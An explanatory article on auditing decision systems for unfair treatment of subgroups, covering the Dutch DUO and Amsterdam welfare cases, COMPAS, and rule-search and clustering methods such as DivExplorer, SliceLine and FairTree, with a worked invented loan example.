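# Explaining which people a decision system treats unfavourably, and why: finding the key attributes and rules

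## What such an explanation must say

Banks, welfare offices and hospitals use decision systems, which are statistical models or fixed sets of rules, to sort people. Such a system may refuse loans, flag people for investigation or misread scans far more often for some groups than for others. Several data analysis methods describe the affected groups with if-then rules that combine a few readable attributes, such as "if an applicant is under 25 and works part-time, the lender refuses half the time". Auditors use these rules to look for discrimination, and developers use them to find where a model goes wrong.

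A full explanation has three parts that are easy to confuse: who the affected people are, which attributes set them apart, and why the system treats them as it does.

### Who, which attributes, and why

Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, scored students on the risk that they were drawing a grant for living away from home while living with their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the scores of 214,599 students from 2014. Its program sorted the students into three clusters of similar records. In one cluster, of 35,042 students, DUO's algorithm had labelled 50% "high risk", compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. This result shows which group was labelled high risk most often, but it identifies that group only by listing its members.

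Students in this cluster were more often in vocational education, lived closer to their parents, and were more often aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The reason for their scores was unusually easy to find because DUO's algorithm was a short set of rules that gave more points to vocational students, younger students and students living near their parents. Being over 25 therefore cannot have raised anyone's score. The older students were presumably in the cluster because of their courses and addresses, so their age helps describe the group but does not explain its treatment. A further question is why DUO treated these traits as signs of abuse. Holstege and colleagues note that the algorithm lacked a justification.

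Researchers make the same distinction between describing unfairness and explaining it. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, classifies methods for measuring unfairness separately from methods for finding its causes. Blau and Fariha (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, separate where a disparity is largest from why it arises. In one of their examples, 78% of manual workers have health insurance, compared with 91% of people across all occupations. Among non-natives the gap is wider, at 65% and 84%. To find a cause, their program needs the analyst to supply a diagram of which attributes influence which. Even a correct diagram doesn't show whether an effect is justified, because, as *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) points out, no data can settle that question.

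### The terms, and a lender to try them on

The numerical example from here on uses an invented lender. It received 10,000 applications and refused 2,000. Its records include each applicant's age and working hours.

| Applicants | Number | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Under 25 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Part-time | 1,500 | 375 | 25% |
| Under 25 and part-time | 500 | 250 | 50% |
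| Under 25, not part-time | 1,500 | 350 | 23.3% |
| 25 or over, part-time | 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% |
| 25 or over, not part-time | 7,000 | 1,275 | 18.2% |

The *unfavourable outcome* is the result under study, here a refusal; in other audits it is a "high risk" label or a wrong prediction. A *subgroup* is any part of the data, defined either by a rule or by a list of its members. A *condition* is a test on one attribute, such as "age under 25", and a *rule* is one or more conditions joined by "and". The *support* of a rule is the share of all records that satisfy it. For example, 500 of the 10,000 applicants are under 25 and part-time, so the rule "age under 25 and part-time" has a support of 5%. The *gap* is the unfavourable rate in the subgroup minus the rate in some comparison group. An *affected group* is a subgroup whose unfavourable rate is markedly higher than the comparison group's.

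Rules are popular because they are readable. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) contrasts the rule "female and white" with a formula that has eighteen weights and a cut-off of −1.12, both describing a disadvantaged subgroup in American survey data on travel time. Hardly anyone could tell from the formula who belongs to the group.

A rule must also be able to combine conditions. In the loan data, being under 25 and working part-time each look mildly unfavourable alone: the lender refuses 30% of under-25s and 25% of part-time workers, against an average of 20%. But of the 1,500 part-time workers, it refuses only 12.5% of the 1,000 aged 25 or over and 50% of the 500 under 25. An auditor who reported that "part-time workers fare worse" would be correct about the group as a whole but wrong about two thirds of its members. If the lender then eased its terms for all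 part-time workers, the change would cover 1,000 people who already did better than average.

Checks on single attributes can miss a problem. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for detecting bias, illustrates this with a small artificial dataset of three invented races and four age bands. The approval rate is the same for every race and for every age band, but the system rejects all the young people of one race, called Blue. Only a test of race and age together reveals this.

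Two more terms come from law. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which discrimination law restricts unequal treatment. Holstege and colleagues list the protected attributes in European law as race and ethnicity, sex and gender, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, nationality, and marital or family status. A *proxy* is an attribute that seems neutral but is correlated with a protected one. Part-time work is a well-known proxy for sex. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in a Spanish pension case about part-time employment, because women made up more than 80% of the country's part-time workers. DUO's algorithm contained no question about origin, but an estimated 41% of the students in the cluster with the most "high risk" labels had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two clusters.

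### Which outcome to count

Many audits count errors rather than refusals, because a refusal may be correct. When a system flags people, a false positive is a person it flags without good cause, and the false positive rate is the share it flags among those who gave no cause. A false negative is a person it misses, and the false negative rate is the share it misses among those who did give cause. For a lender trying to predict default, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Whether a false negative harms the person depends on the setting. It spares a benefit claimant an investigation, but it may leave a patient untreated.

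The choice of measure can change who counts as affected. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined a model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. These are the newsroom's figures for the first version of the model, except for the false negative rates, which are calculated from the other rows.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
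|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who gave no cause (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Missed, among those who gave cause (false negative rate) | about 56% | about 41% |

Non-Dutch applicants come off worse in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants in the fourth. The model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated. An applicant who had made no mistake would probably care most about the third row, which gives their chance of being wrongly flagged.

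Medical models present the same choice. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) covers 17 subgroups that a search procedure found in the results of a model for detecting an enlarged heart. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model catches, differed significantly between the subgroup and everybody else in 6 of the 17. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, differed significantly in 8. Part of the variation in accuracy may come from the patients rather than the model, because the share of people with the condition ranged from 8% to 61% across the subgroups.

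Often the auditor can study only the decisions themselves, because calculating error rates requires knowing which decisions were correct. DUO had checked the real living situation of only 3,179 students, so Holstege and colleagues studied the "high risk" label itself. Similarly, lenders never learn whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid. In the loan example, the unfavourable outcome is refusal, and the 50% refusal rate among young part-time workers does not show how many of those 250 refusals were mistakes.

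### Compared with whom

A gap means little until the auditor names the comparison group. One option is everyone outside the subgroup. The lender refused 18.4% of applicants who are not young part-time workers (1,750 of 9,500), which is 31.6 percentage points lower than the rate for young part-time workers. Holstege and colleagues compared their clusters in this way. In one cluster, half the students were "high risk", compared with roughly 14% of students outside it.

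Another option is to compare the share of people treated unfavourably in the subgroup with the share among everyone in the dataset, including the subgroup. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (Atzmueller, Bohne and Windler, 2024) gives this as the simplest form of the task. For the young part-time workers, the shares are 50% and 20%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

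Let *s* be the support of the rule, *p* the rate in the subgroup and *q* the rate outside it. The overall rate is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*, and subtracting it from *p* leaves (1 − *s*)(*p* − *q*). The gap against the whole population is thus the gap against everyone else multiplied by 1 − *s*. For a rule with 5% support the difference is trivial, since a gap of 31.6 percentage points against everyone else becomes 0.95 × 31.6 = 30 points against the whole population. For a subgroup that makes up half the population, the gap is halved, so an auditor who compares large groups with the population average will understate how differently the system treats them.

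Neither of these comparisons holds anything else equal. A stricter one compares members of the subgroup with similar people who differ in a protected attribute, such as age. Among part-time workers, the lender refuses 50% of those under 25 and 12.5% of the rest, a gap of 37.5 points. Among applicants who do not work part-time, it refuses 23.3% of those under 25 and 18.2% of the rest, a gap of about 5 points, roughly a seventh as large.

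Broader comparisons can miss differences within a subgroup, as Xu and Vreeken (2026) show in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*. In their wage data, the incomes of people aged 45 to 70 with a middling-to-high level of education are distributed almost exactly like those of the whole population, so a search for unusual subgroups would miss this group. Within it, however, the incomes of men and women differ significantly. The direction of a difference can also reverse within a subgroup. In American health-survey data that Blau and Fariha discuss, 37% of men often feel nervous, compared with 45% of everyone else, but among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctor has advised exercise, the figures are 47% for men and 43% for the others.

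An intermediate version compares the group with everyone in the same context. *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, has an example in which a city office denies a benefit to 75% of black applicants in New York and 25% of all New York applicants. The corresponding figures for the lender would be 50% of young part-time workers and 25% of all part-time workers.

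Comparing similar people is difficult because an auditor must decide which attributes to match. Two part-time workers may still differ in income and debts, but the more attributes the auditor matches, the fewer people remain to compare. Matching can also hide the disadvantage under study. If women work part-time more often than men and the lender penalises part-time work, comparing part-time women with part-time men leaves out the harm women suffer because of their working hours.

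The EU's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which bans discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, uses a narrower comparison for direct discrimination than for indirect discrimination. Under Article 2 (as reproduced by LawPlayer), direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another "in a comparable situation". Indirect discrimination concerns an apparently neutral rule that puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage "compared with other persons", whose situations need not match theirs. An auditor who has measured only the gap between a group and everyone else therefore has evidence that is relevant to indirect discrimination but has very little bearing on direct discrimination.

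### Where the methods come from, and three routes to a rule

Data mining researchers were describing groups by rules well before anyone applied the approach to discrimination. Klösgen in 1996 and Wrobel in 1997 defined *subgroup discovery* as the task of finding subgroups of a population that are as large as possible and in which a property of interest is most unusually distributed. In 2001 Bay and Pazzani described *contrast-set learning*, which takes groups the analyst has already defined and looks for combinations of attribute values that are much more common in one group than in another. *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery* (Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb, 2009) proved that each task can be converted into the other. In the loan data, subgroup discovery would pick out the young part-time workers because the lender refuses 50% of them and only 20% of all applicants. Contrast-set learning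 would use the same counts but divide them by the total numbers of refused and accepted applicants, and would find that young part-time workers make up 12.5% of the refused but 3.1% of the accepted.

Because these methods aim at understanding, they can keep rules that a predictive program would drop. Kralj Novak and colleagues use a toy survey of 14 people, five of whom disapprove of a proposal. All three single men disapprove, as do four of the seven men overall. A predictive program would normally keep only one of these two rules. A descriptive program reports both, since the narrower rule is more reliable and the broader one covers four of the five people who disapprove. An audit of the lender should likewise report both "under 25" and "under 25 and part-time". By 2008 Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini were mining records of past decisions for discriminatory practices.

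Analysts now find rules in one of three ways. One is to search the data directly, scoring many combinations of conditions and keeping the best. The toolkit of Matilla and colleagues does this and returns rules such as "age between 18 and 25 and sex male".

They can instead find a group first and describe it afterwards. In the DUO audit, the program formed clusters and the auditors then looked at what their members had in common. The description can also be a set of rules. Škrlj, Kralj and Lavrač (2019), in *Embedding-based Silhouette Community Detection*, found closely connected communities in a network of proteins, then ran a subgroup-discovery program to describe each one with rules that used terms from a biological vocabulary.

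The remaining approach starts with individual cases. For each refused applicant, the auditor checks whether the lender accepted other people with nearly the same finances, and flags the refusal if it did. A rule-learning program then looks for what the flagged applicants share. Because the comparison with similar people comes first, all later results depend on how the auditor measured similarity.

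## Searching the data for rules

The most direct way to find a rule is to search the records. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini applied this idea to discrimination in 2008 and set out the full method in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010). They argue that an analyst may see no discrimination against women overall even though older women find it extremely hard to get a car loan. Ordinary statistics can test for this once somebody suspects it, but nobody can think of every such case in advance. Their program therefore goes through all the combinations of attributes that occur often enough in the data.

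### Rules of the form "A and B lead to C"

In their notation, a rule has the form "A and B lead to C". C is the decision, such as a refusal. A is one or more conditions that the auditor has listed beforehand as potentially discriminatory, such as being a foreign worker. B is the remaining conditions, which they call the context. The *confidence* of a rule, written conf, is the share of people meeting the conditions who received the decision. The rule "under 25 and part-time lead to refusal" has a confidence of 50%, the refusal rate for that group.

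To measure how much A adds, Ruggieri and colleagues divide this by the confidence of the same rule without A. They call the result the *extended lift*:

extended lift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

Suppose the auditor lists part-time work as A, because it is a proxy for sex, and takes "under 25" as the context. The lender refuses 50% of part-time workers under 25 and 30% of all under-25s, so the extended lift is 0.50/0.30 = 1.67. If the auditor instead lists age as A and takes part-time work as the context, the extended lift is 0.50/0.25 = 2, because the lender refuses 25% of all part-time workers. Both figures describe the same 250 refusals, so an extended lift means little unless the auditor also states the context.

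The extended lift can also be read as a measure of how over-represented a group is among those who lose out, which is closer to the language of discrimination law. Part-time workers make up 25% of the lender's under-25s but 41.7% of the under-25s it refused, and 41.7/25 is again 1.67.

A weakness of ratios is that they can make the same gap look small or large, depending on which label is compared. The German credit data, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers labelled as good or bad risks, provides an example. Among customers with no checking account who wanted to buy a used car, 96.3% had the good label, compared with 84.6% of the women in that group who were not single. The extended lift for the good label is 0.88, which suggests little disparity. For the bad label, the shares are 3.7% and 15.4%, and the extended lift is 4.15. The gap is 11.7 percentage points for both labels. Ruggieri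 and colleagues therefore calculate both ratios and use the larger.

Their program first finds every combination of conditions and decision that occurs in at least a given share of the records. It works out each rule's confidence from the counts, then separates the rules that contain a listed attribute from those that don't. For each rule that contains one, it looks up the same rule without that attribute and divides the first rule's confidence by the second's. It flags the rule if the ratio reaches a limit set by the auditor.

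One rule found in the German data concerns women who were not single, had a skilled job, owned real estate and had been in work for one to four years. Of these women, 48% had the bad label, compared with 20% of everyone in the same context, which gives an extended lift of 2.39. The paper gives the rule's support as 1.1%, but this figure includes only the women with the bad label. The rule is therefore based on about 23 women, 11 of whom had that label.

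Another rule, about people over 52 with large savings and one to four years in work, has an extended lift of 9. Its context contains 18 people. Two of them had the bad label, and they were the only two over 52. Ranking by extended lift would put this rule well above the one about skilled women, although this rule describes only two people.

The search also produces far more rules than anyone can read. On data about 1,000 customers, it returned 1.45 million rules containing a listed attribute with a minimum support of 1%, and 20 million with a minimum of 0.3%. Later programs differ mainly in how they reduce this number.

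### Scoring every rule: DivExplorer

In 2021 Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, introduced DivExplorer, which needs no list of suspect attributes. It scores each rule by its *divergence*:

divergence = *f*(subgroup) − *f*(whole dataset)

Here *f* can be any rate, such as the refusal rate or the false positive rate. Divergence is the gap between a subgroup's rate and the rate for the whole dataset. For the young part-time workers, it is 30 percentage points.

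The search runs as follows:

1. List every single condition, such as "part-time" or "age under 25", and count the records that satisfy it.
2. Discard the conditions with too little support and combine the rest into pairs, then threes, discarding again at each length.
3. During the same count, tally how many people in each subgroup had the unfavourable outcome, and calculate the gap from the tallies.
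4. Rank the surviving rules by gap.

Step 2 matters because there are so many possible rules. If the lender recorded ten attributes with four values each, a rule could use any one of an attribute's four values or leave the attribute out. That makes 5¹⁰ − 1 possible rules, or about 9.8 million, which is nearly a thousand per applicant. But adding a condition to a rule never adds people to the subgroup. If the minimum is 100 people and only 80 applicants are widowed and work part-time, every longer rule with those two conditions also covers at most 80, so the program can skip them all.

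Adding a condition to a rule can raise or lower the gap. The lender refuses part-time workers 5 points more often than average. Adding "under 25" raises the gap to 30 points, while adding "25 or over" lowers it to −7.5 points. Neither a small nor a large gap for a short rule justifies ignoring the longer ones, so DivExplorer scores every rule above the support threshold.

Pastor and colleagues tried it on COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, using records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Of the defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 8.8% as high risk. This false positive rate was 30.8% among black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, who made up 13% of all defendants. It was 15.0% for all black men, but 9.7% for black men with no prior offences, which is close to the overall figure.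 Pastor and colleagues call a condition that shrinks a gap in this way *corrective*, and a search that stopped at "black men" would miss it.

With a minimum support of 1%, the complete search took less than 20 seconds on five of six datasets and less than 150 seconds on the other. Pastor and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide a rule's gap among its conditions, a step in ranking the attributes.

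### Stopping early and skipping safely

Slice Finder, an earlier program, is built for a reader who wants a handful of short rules about large groups. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, score a rule by its *effect size*, which compares the model's average error inside the subgroup with its average error outside:

effect size = √2 × (mean inside − mean outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

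An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. Slice Finder reports a rule if its effect size reaches a threshold, the difference passes a significance test, and no shorter version of the rule already qualifies. It checks all one-condition rules first, then those with two conditions, and stops once it has as many rules as the user requested.

A user who lowers the effect-size threshold to catch more problems may miss the most serious one. In the loan data, if a refusal counts as an error of 1 and an acceptance as 0, the effect size is 0.30 for "under 25", 0.14 for "part-time" and 0.71 for the two together. With a threshold of 0.25, Slice Finder would report "under 25" and never examine the young part-time workers. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments, "under 25" would not qualify, so the search would continue and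 find that group.

Pastor and colleagues observed the same thing in a test with 50,000 artificial records and ten yes/no attributes. They planted errors in records where the first three attributes were all "yes" or all "no". DivExplorer ranked these two groups first. Slice Finder, on its default settings, stopped after returning six groups, each defined by only two of the three conditions. It found the full groups only when the researchers raised the threshold to 1.65. The test favours DivExplorer because the planted groups need exactly three conditions, but real discrimination can also depend on three conditions together.

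Another way to save time is to skip only those rules that cannot make the final list. SliceLine, from Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, gives each rule a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (average error in subgroup / average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (all records / records in subgroup − 1)

The user sets the weight α between 0 and 1. A higher α puts more emphasis on errors and less on size. The whole dataset always scores zero, and SliceLine returns only rules with positive scores.

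Average error, like the gap, can rise or fall as conditions are added, but a subgroup's total error cannot rise. Suppose 150 of the lender's applicants are widowed and it refused 15 of them. If a subgroup must have at least 100 people, the highest possible refusal rate in a subgroup of the widowed is 15%, when all 15 refusals fall in a group of 100. This is below the overall 20%, so SliceLine can skip every rule that adds conditions to "widowed". It uses the same reasoning to skip rules that could not beat the best ones found so far. The rules it returns are guaranteed to be the true top scorers, whereas Slice Finder has no such guarantee.

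However, they have the highest scores only for a given α, and the choice of α matters a great deal. The table gives the scores for the loan data, with refusals again treated as errors.

| Rule | Gap against everyone (DivExplorer) | Effect size (Slice Finder) | SliceLine score, α = 0.95 | SliceLine score, α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 10 points | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Part-time | 5 points | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.34 |
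| Under 25 and part-time | 30 points | 0.71 | 0.48 | −0.55 |

At α = 0.95, the young part-time workers have the highest score. At 0.90, they have the lowest score of the three and drop out of the results, because the penalty for being only 5% of applicants outweighs their refusal rate, which is two and a half times the average. An auditor who uses SliceLine should run it with several values of α.

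### Cutting age and income into bands

DivExplorer, Slice Finder and SliceLine work with categories, so someone must first divide age, income and other numerical attributes into bands. If the lender's records gave age only by decade, no search could return the group "under 25".

Narrow bands reveal larger gaps but leave fewer people to combine with other conditions. *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) illustrates this with COMPAS. The false positive rate is 21.9% for defendants with more than three prior offences and 38.4% for those with more than eight. But only 1% of defendants are under 27 with more than eight prior offences, so a search with a minimum support of 5% would discard that group. Defendants under 27 with more than three prior offences make up 5%, and their false positive rate is 37.7%.

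The program H-DivExplorer divides each numerical attribute into bands and keeps bands of several widths. It considers every cut that leaves enough records on both sides, and picks the one where the two parts differ most from the whole, allowing for their size. It then cuts each part again in the same way. On COMPAS it first divided prior offences at three, then the upper part at eight. The search can use bands from any level, so one rule may combine a narrow age band with a wide band for offences.

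The table shows the largest gap in false positive rate, in percentage points, that each approach found in the COMPAS data.

| Minimum support | Bands set by hand | Narrowest automatic bands only | Automatic bands of all widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.0 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| 2.5% | 29.2 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| 1% | 61.8 | 66.2 | 74.5 |

In the first two rows, about nine tenths of the improvement over hand-made bands comes from better cut points and the rest from mixing widths. Mixing widths helped much more with artificial data in which errors peaked around one point defined by three numerical attributes. In that data, with a minimum support of 5%, the largest gap was 4.5 points using only the narrowest bands and 22.9 points using bands of all widths. H-DivExplorer places its cuts where the gap is large, so the gaps it reports are likely to be smaller in new data.

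FairTree doesn't need bands. Debelak (2026) adapted it from methods for checking whether exam questions are fair to different groups. It sorts the records by a numerical attribute, keeps a running total of how far each person's result lies from the average, and splits the records where the total peaks. If we use refusals instead of prediction errors on the loan data, each refused applicant adds 0.8 to the total and each accepted one subtracts 0.2. If the refusal rate changes only at age 25, the total rises to a peak of 200 over the 2,000 applicants under 25, then falls back to zero over the 8,000 older ones.

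FairTree checks that a peak is more than chance by dividing it by the standard deviation of the results times the square root of the number of records. For age this gives 200/(0.4 × 100) = 5, above the limit of 1.36 for a single test at the usual 5% significance level. Working hours give a lower value, 1.9, so FairTree would divide the applicants by age first and then repeat the procedure within each part. Among the under-25s, it would then separate part-time workers from the rest. For prediction errors, a second test distinguishes a model whose predictions are consistently too high or too low for a group from one whose predictions are erratic.

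Debelak tested this on simulated essay marks. With 500 essays, and predictions shifted by 0.2 of a mark for half of them, the running-total test raised an alarm in 93.5% of runs. With no shift, it raised a false alarm in 3.1% of runs. SliceLine, with α at 0.9, raised an alarm in 33.9% of runs with the shift and 25.6% of runs without it.

SliceLine found nothing in any of these simulations with α at 0.6. Under its scoring formula, a subgroup containing half the records then scores above zero only if its average error is more than 1.67 times the overall average. In the simulations with two equal groups, even the largest shift, 0.4 of a mark, raised the subgroup's average error to only about 1.2 times the overall average. These results therefore reflect the value of α more than the search itself.

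Another simulation involved pupils aged 13 to 18, with a shift for those under 15. The running-total test identified age in every run. SliceLine, which received age in four bands, did so in 2% of runs. Debelak also tried a version of FairTree that uses exact ages and a different significance test, based on shuffling the records. It identified age in only 4% of runs, so the sensitivity of the test mattered as well as the banding.

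Bands clearly caused errors in a trial on Adult, an extract of US census data used to predict who earns over $50,000. Debelak added a constant error to a model's predictions for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone working more than 55 hours a week. FairTree flagged both attributes and did not flag a shuffled copy of age included as a control. When Debelak grouped age and hours into bands of ten, FairTree placed the age break at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine, given the same bands, missed both planted faults and returned "sex = male".

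FairTree can also miss groups, because it examines one attribute at a time. In the artificial data of Matilla and colleagues, where only race and age together reveal the rejected group, FairTree would find no difference on either attribute alone and would stop before combining them. DivExplorer would find the group if the group had enough support.

Correlated attributes can also lead the running-total test to the wrong attribute. In one simulation, Debelak penalised essays on a certain topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The test detected a problem in every run but correctly identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of them.

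### Minimum support, rule length and near-duplicates

The support threshold affects every gap that a search reports. A subgroup's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so if an auditor divides a subgroup, at least one part will have a gap at least as large as the whole subgroup's. Ranking by gap therefore favours groups close to the minimum size. With the hand-made COMPAS bands, lowering the minimum from 5% to 1% raised the largest gap from 22.0 to 61.8 points, while the top-ranked group went from 13% of defendants to 2%. Audits that use different thresholds can't be compared by their largest gaps.

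A high size threshold has the opposite problem of missing small groups. If it is set at 1% of the lender's applicants, which is 100 people, a minority of 80 can never appear in the results, however badly the lender treats them. Sagadeeva and Boehm set SliceLine's default minimum at 1% of the records or 32 records, whichever is larger. The Python library Sliceline sets it at 10 records. Slice Finder has no minimum size and relies on its significance test. When Pastor and colleagues raised Slice Finder's effect-size threshold to 1 on their artificial data, the rule with the largest effect covered 13 of the 10,000 records.

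Limiting the number of conditions shortens the search further. With ten attributes of four values each, there are 760 possible rules of one or two conditions and 8,440 of up to three, compared with 9.8 million of any length. The Python library allows four conditions by default. On census data with many correlated columns, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four, because even long rules covered large groups and the search could discard very little. Short rules are also easier to read, but a limit of two would have excluded the four-condition COMPAS rule.

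The highest-ranked rules tend to be versions of the same rule, whatever the limits. In the Adult data, the three largest gaps in false positive rate that DivExplorer found were all for married professionals, with added conditions such as "white" or "no capital gains". To reduce this repetition, DivExplorer drops any rule that contains a condition whose removal changes the gap by no more than a set amount. With this threshold at 5 percentage points, the list fell from 4,534 rules to 40, and the first became "married and professional", with a gap of 43.4 points instead of 46.9. In the loan data, "under 25 and part-time" would stay on the list, because removing either condition changes its gap by at least 20 points.

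This pruning can also remove useful rules. The gap for black men with no prior offences in the COMPAS data is 0.9 points, and dropping the condition "men" changes it by only 1 point. A 5-point setting would therefore delete the rule that showed where the excess disappears. An auditor should look for corrective conditions before pruning.

### Rules limited to protected attributes

A complete search may return a rule about savings and job tenure when the auditor's question is about race or sex. *TESTSGD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests neural networks using rules that contain only protected attributes. It divides age into ten equal intervals and joins neighbouring ones, so a rule can cover ages 40 to 60. A rule can also cover several races. These limits leave few enough candidate rules to test one by one, perhaps a couple of hundred for a dataset with sex, race and age. Zhang and colleagues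 required each rule to have a support of at least 5%.

To test a rule, TestSGD creates at least 1,000 artificial people who satisfy it and 1,000 who don't, by taking real records and slightly changing the attributes that the rule doesn't mention. It runs the network on both sets and compares the results, adding more people until the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points. When TestSGD was applied to a network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, it found that the network predicted a pass for 84.5% of Asian and black men and 99.5% of everyone else.

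Its score ignores the direction of the difference, so a rule may describe the group that is treated better. The highest-scoring rule for a network trained on COMPAS data covers men aged 40 or over who are Hispanic or of "other" race. The network predicted high risk for 20.7% of them and 83.1% of everyone else, so the difference favours the men in the rule.

An odder rule, from a bank's marketing data, is "age 10 to 90". The network predicted that 3.3% of these clients would open a term deposit, compared with 41.5% of the others. The rule covers nearly everyone, and the unusual group is the few clients aged 90 or over, but Zhang and colleagues describe the result as discrimination against young clients. The 5% minimum applies only to the people inside a rule, so a tiny group outside it can still produce a high score.

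Restricting the attributes also makes some findings impossible. If TestSGD were given only age and sex, it could show that the lender refuses under-25s more often, but not that most of the difference concerns those who work part-time.

### Choosing a search

An auditor who has only a file of past decisions and a legal question about particular groups can start with extended lift, which compares people within the same context. An auditor who can run the model can use TestSGD to answer a similar question, as long as somebody checks the direction of each difference and the size of the group the rule doesn't cover.

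If nobody knows which attributes matter, DivExplorer is the better choice for a dataset of ordinary size, and H-DivExplorer if several attributes are numerical. Pastor and colleagues tested how useful such output is to readers. They gave a model trained on COMPAS data a bias against people over 45 charged with misdemeanours, then asked 35 computer science students to name the groups most affected by errors. Of those who received DivExplorer's results, 89% named the planted group or one of its two conditions. Most of those who received Slice Finder's results named only one condition, because Slice Finder had stopped before combining the two.

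Slice Finder still suits a developer who wants a few broad weaknesses to work on and can investigate each one by hand. SliceLine suits very large datasets. On a cluster of 13 machines, it searched 192 million advertising records for rules of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. FairTree is worth trying when the sample is small and the unfavourable treatment probably depends on a numeric attribute such as age. An auditor who suspects that two attributes matter only in combination should also run DivExplorer.

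## Describing a group that has no rule yet

A rule search builds each group from conditions, so every group it finds already has a description. Clustering programs instead sort records into groups of similar people and return only a list of each group's members. Someone must then describe what those members have in common. That description can fit the group badly, or fit it well and still mislead readers about how the system decides.

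### Splitting where outcomes vary most

Ordinary clustering ignores how a system treated people. *Bias-aware hierarchical clustering* uses this information to decide which groups to examine more closely. The program that Holstege and colleagues ran on the Dutch student data works as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one whose outcomes vary most, as measured by the standard deviation.
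3. Split it into two groups of similar people.
4. Keep the split if both parts have at least a minimum number of members. Otherwise leave the cluster whole.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when no cluster is left to try or after a set number of rounds.

The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome with rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when *p* is 50%. In the loan data, the next cluster the program picks would therefore always be the one whose refusal rate is closest to 50%.

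Step 3 uses a standard clustering method, usually k-means if the attributes are numerical. K-means places two centres among the records, assigns each record to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until nothing changes. For categories, k-modes does the same but uses the most common value of each attribute as the centre, and measures distance by counting the attributes on which a record differs from the centre.

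Suppose the program's only data on the lender's applicants are whether each is under 25 and whether each works part-time. With the starting centres that Holstege and colleagues use, k-modes first separates the 2,000 under-25s from the 8,000 older applicants. The refusal rates are 30% and 17.5%, and the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.38, so the program next splits the under-25s into 1,500 people who do not work part-time and 500 who do. Their refusal rates are 23.3% and 50%. If the minimum cluster size is 500 or less, the program accepts this split and finds the young part-time workers. If the minimum is 1,000, it rejects the split and reports all the under-25s as one cluster.

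The split does not take refusals into account, so it can be based on an irrelevant attribute. If half the applicants in every age and hours group rented their homes, half owned them, and the lender ignored housing, k-means would still divide the applicants by housing first, because housing varies more than age or hours. The young part-time workers would then be in two branches of 250 each, and a minimum size of 500 would prevent the program from isolating either half.

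### From recommendations to errors

The method comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products and tend to serve people with mainstream tastes best. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, clustered users by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a recommender uses to represent them. The numbers in an embedding have no names, so a cluster of similar embeddings has no readable description. The researchers then used a separate explanatory model to find which descriptive attributes best characterised each poorly served cluster. On one artificial and two real datasets, their method found larger disparities than other clustering methods did.

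Selma Muhammad adapted the method for the City of Amsterdam, which wanted to check its algorithms without having to name the vulnerable groups in advance. This version adds the algorithm's errors to the data as an attribute, so that people the algorithm misjudged are more likely to end up in the same cluster. It chooses which cluster to split by comparing the algorithm's accuracy in each cluster with its accuracy in all the others.

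The weight given to errors strongly affects which records k-means groups together. Suppose the program codes age, working hours and refusal as 0 or 1, treats a refusal as an error, and multiplies the refusal code by a weight. k-means measures the distance between two records by adding up their squared differences. Two refused applicants who differ in both age and hours are 2 apart. Two applicants with the same age and hours, one refused and one accepted, are 1 apart if the weight is 1, but 9 apart if it is 3.

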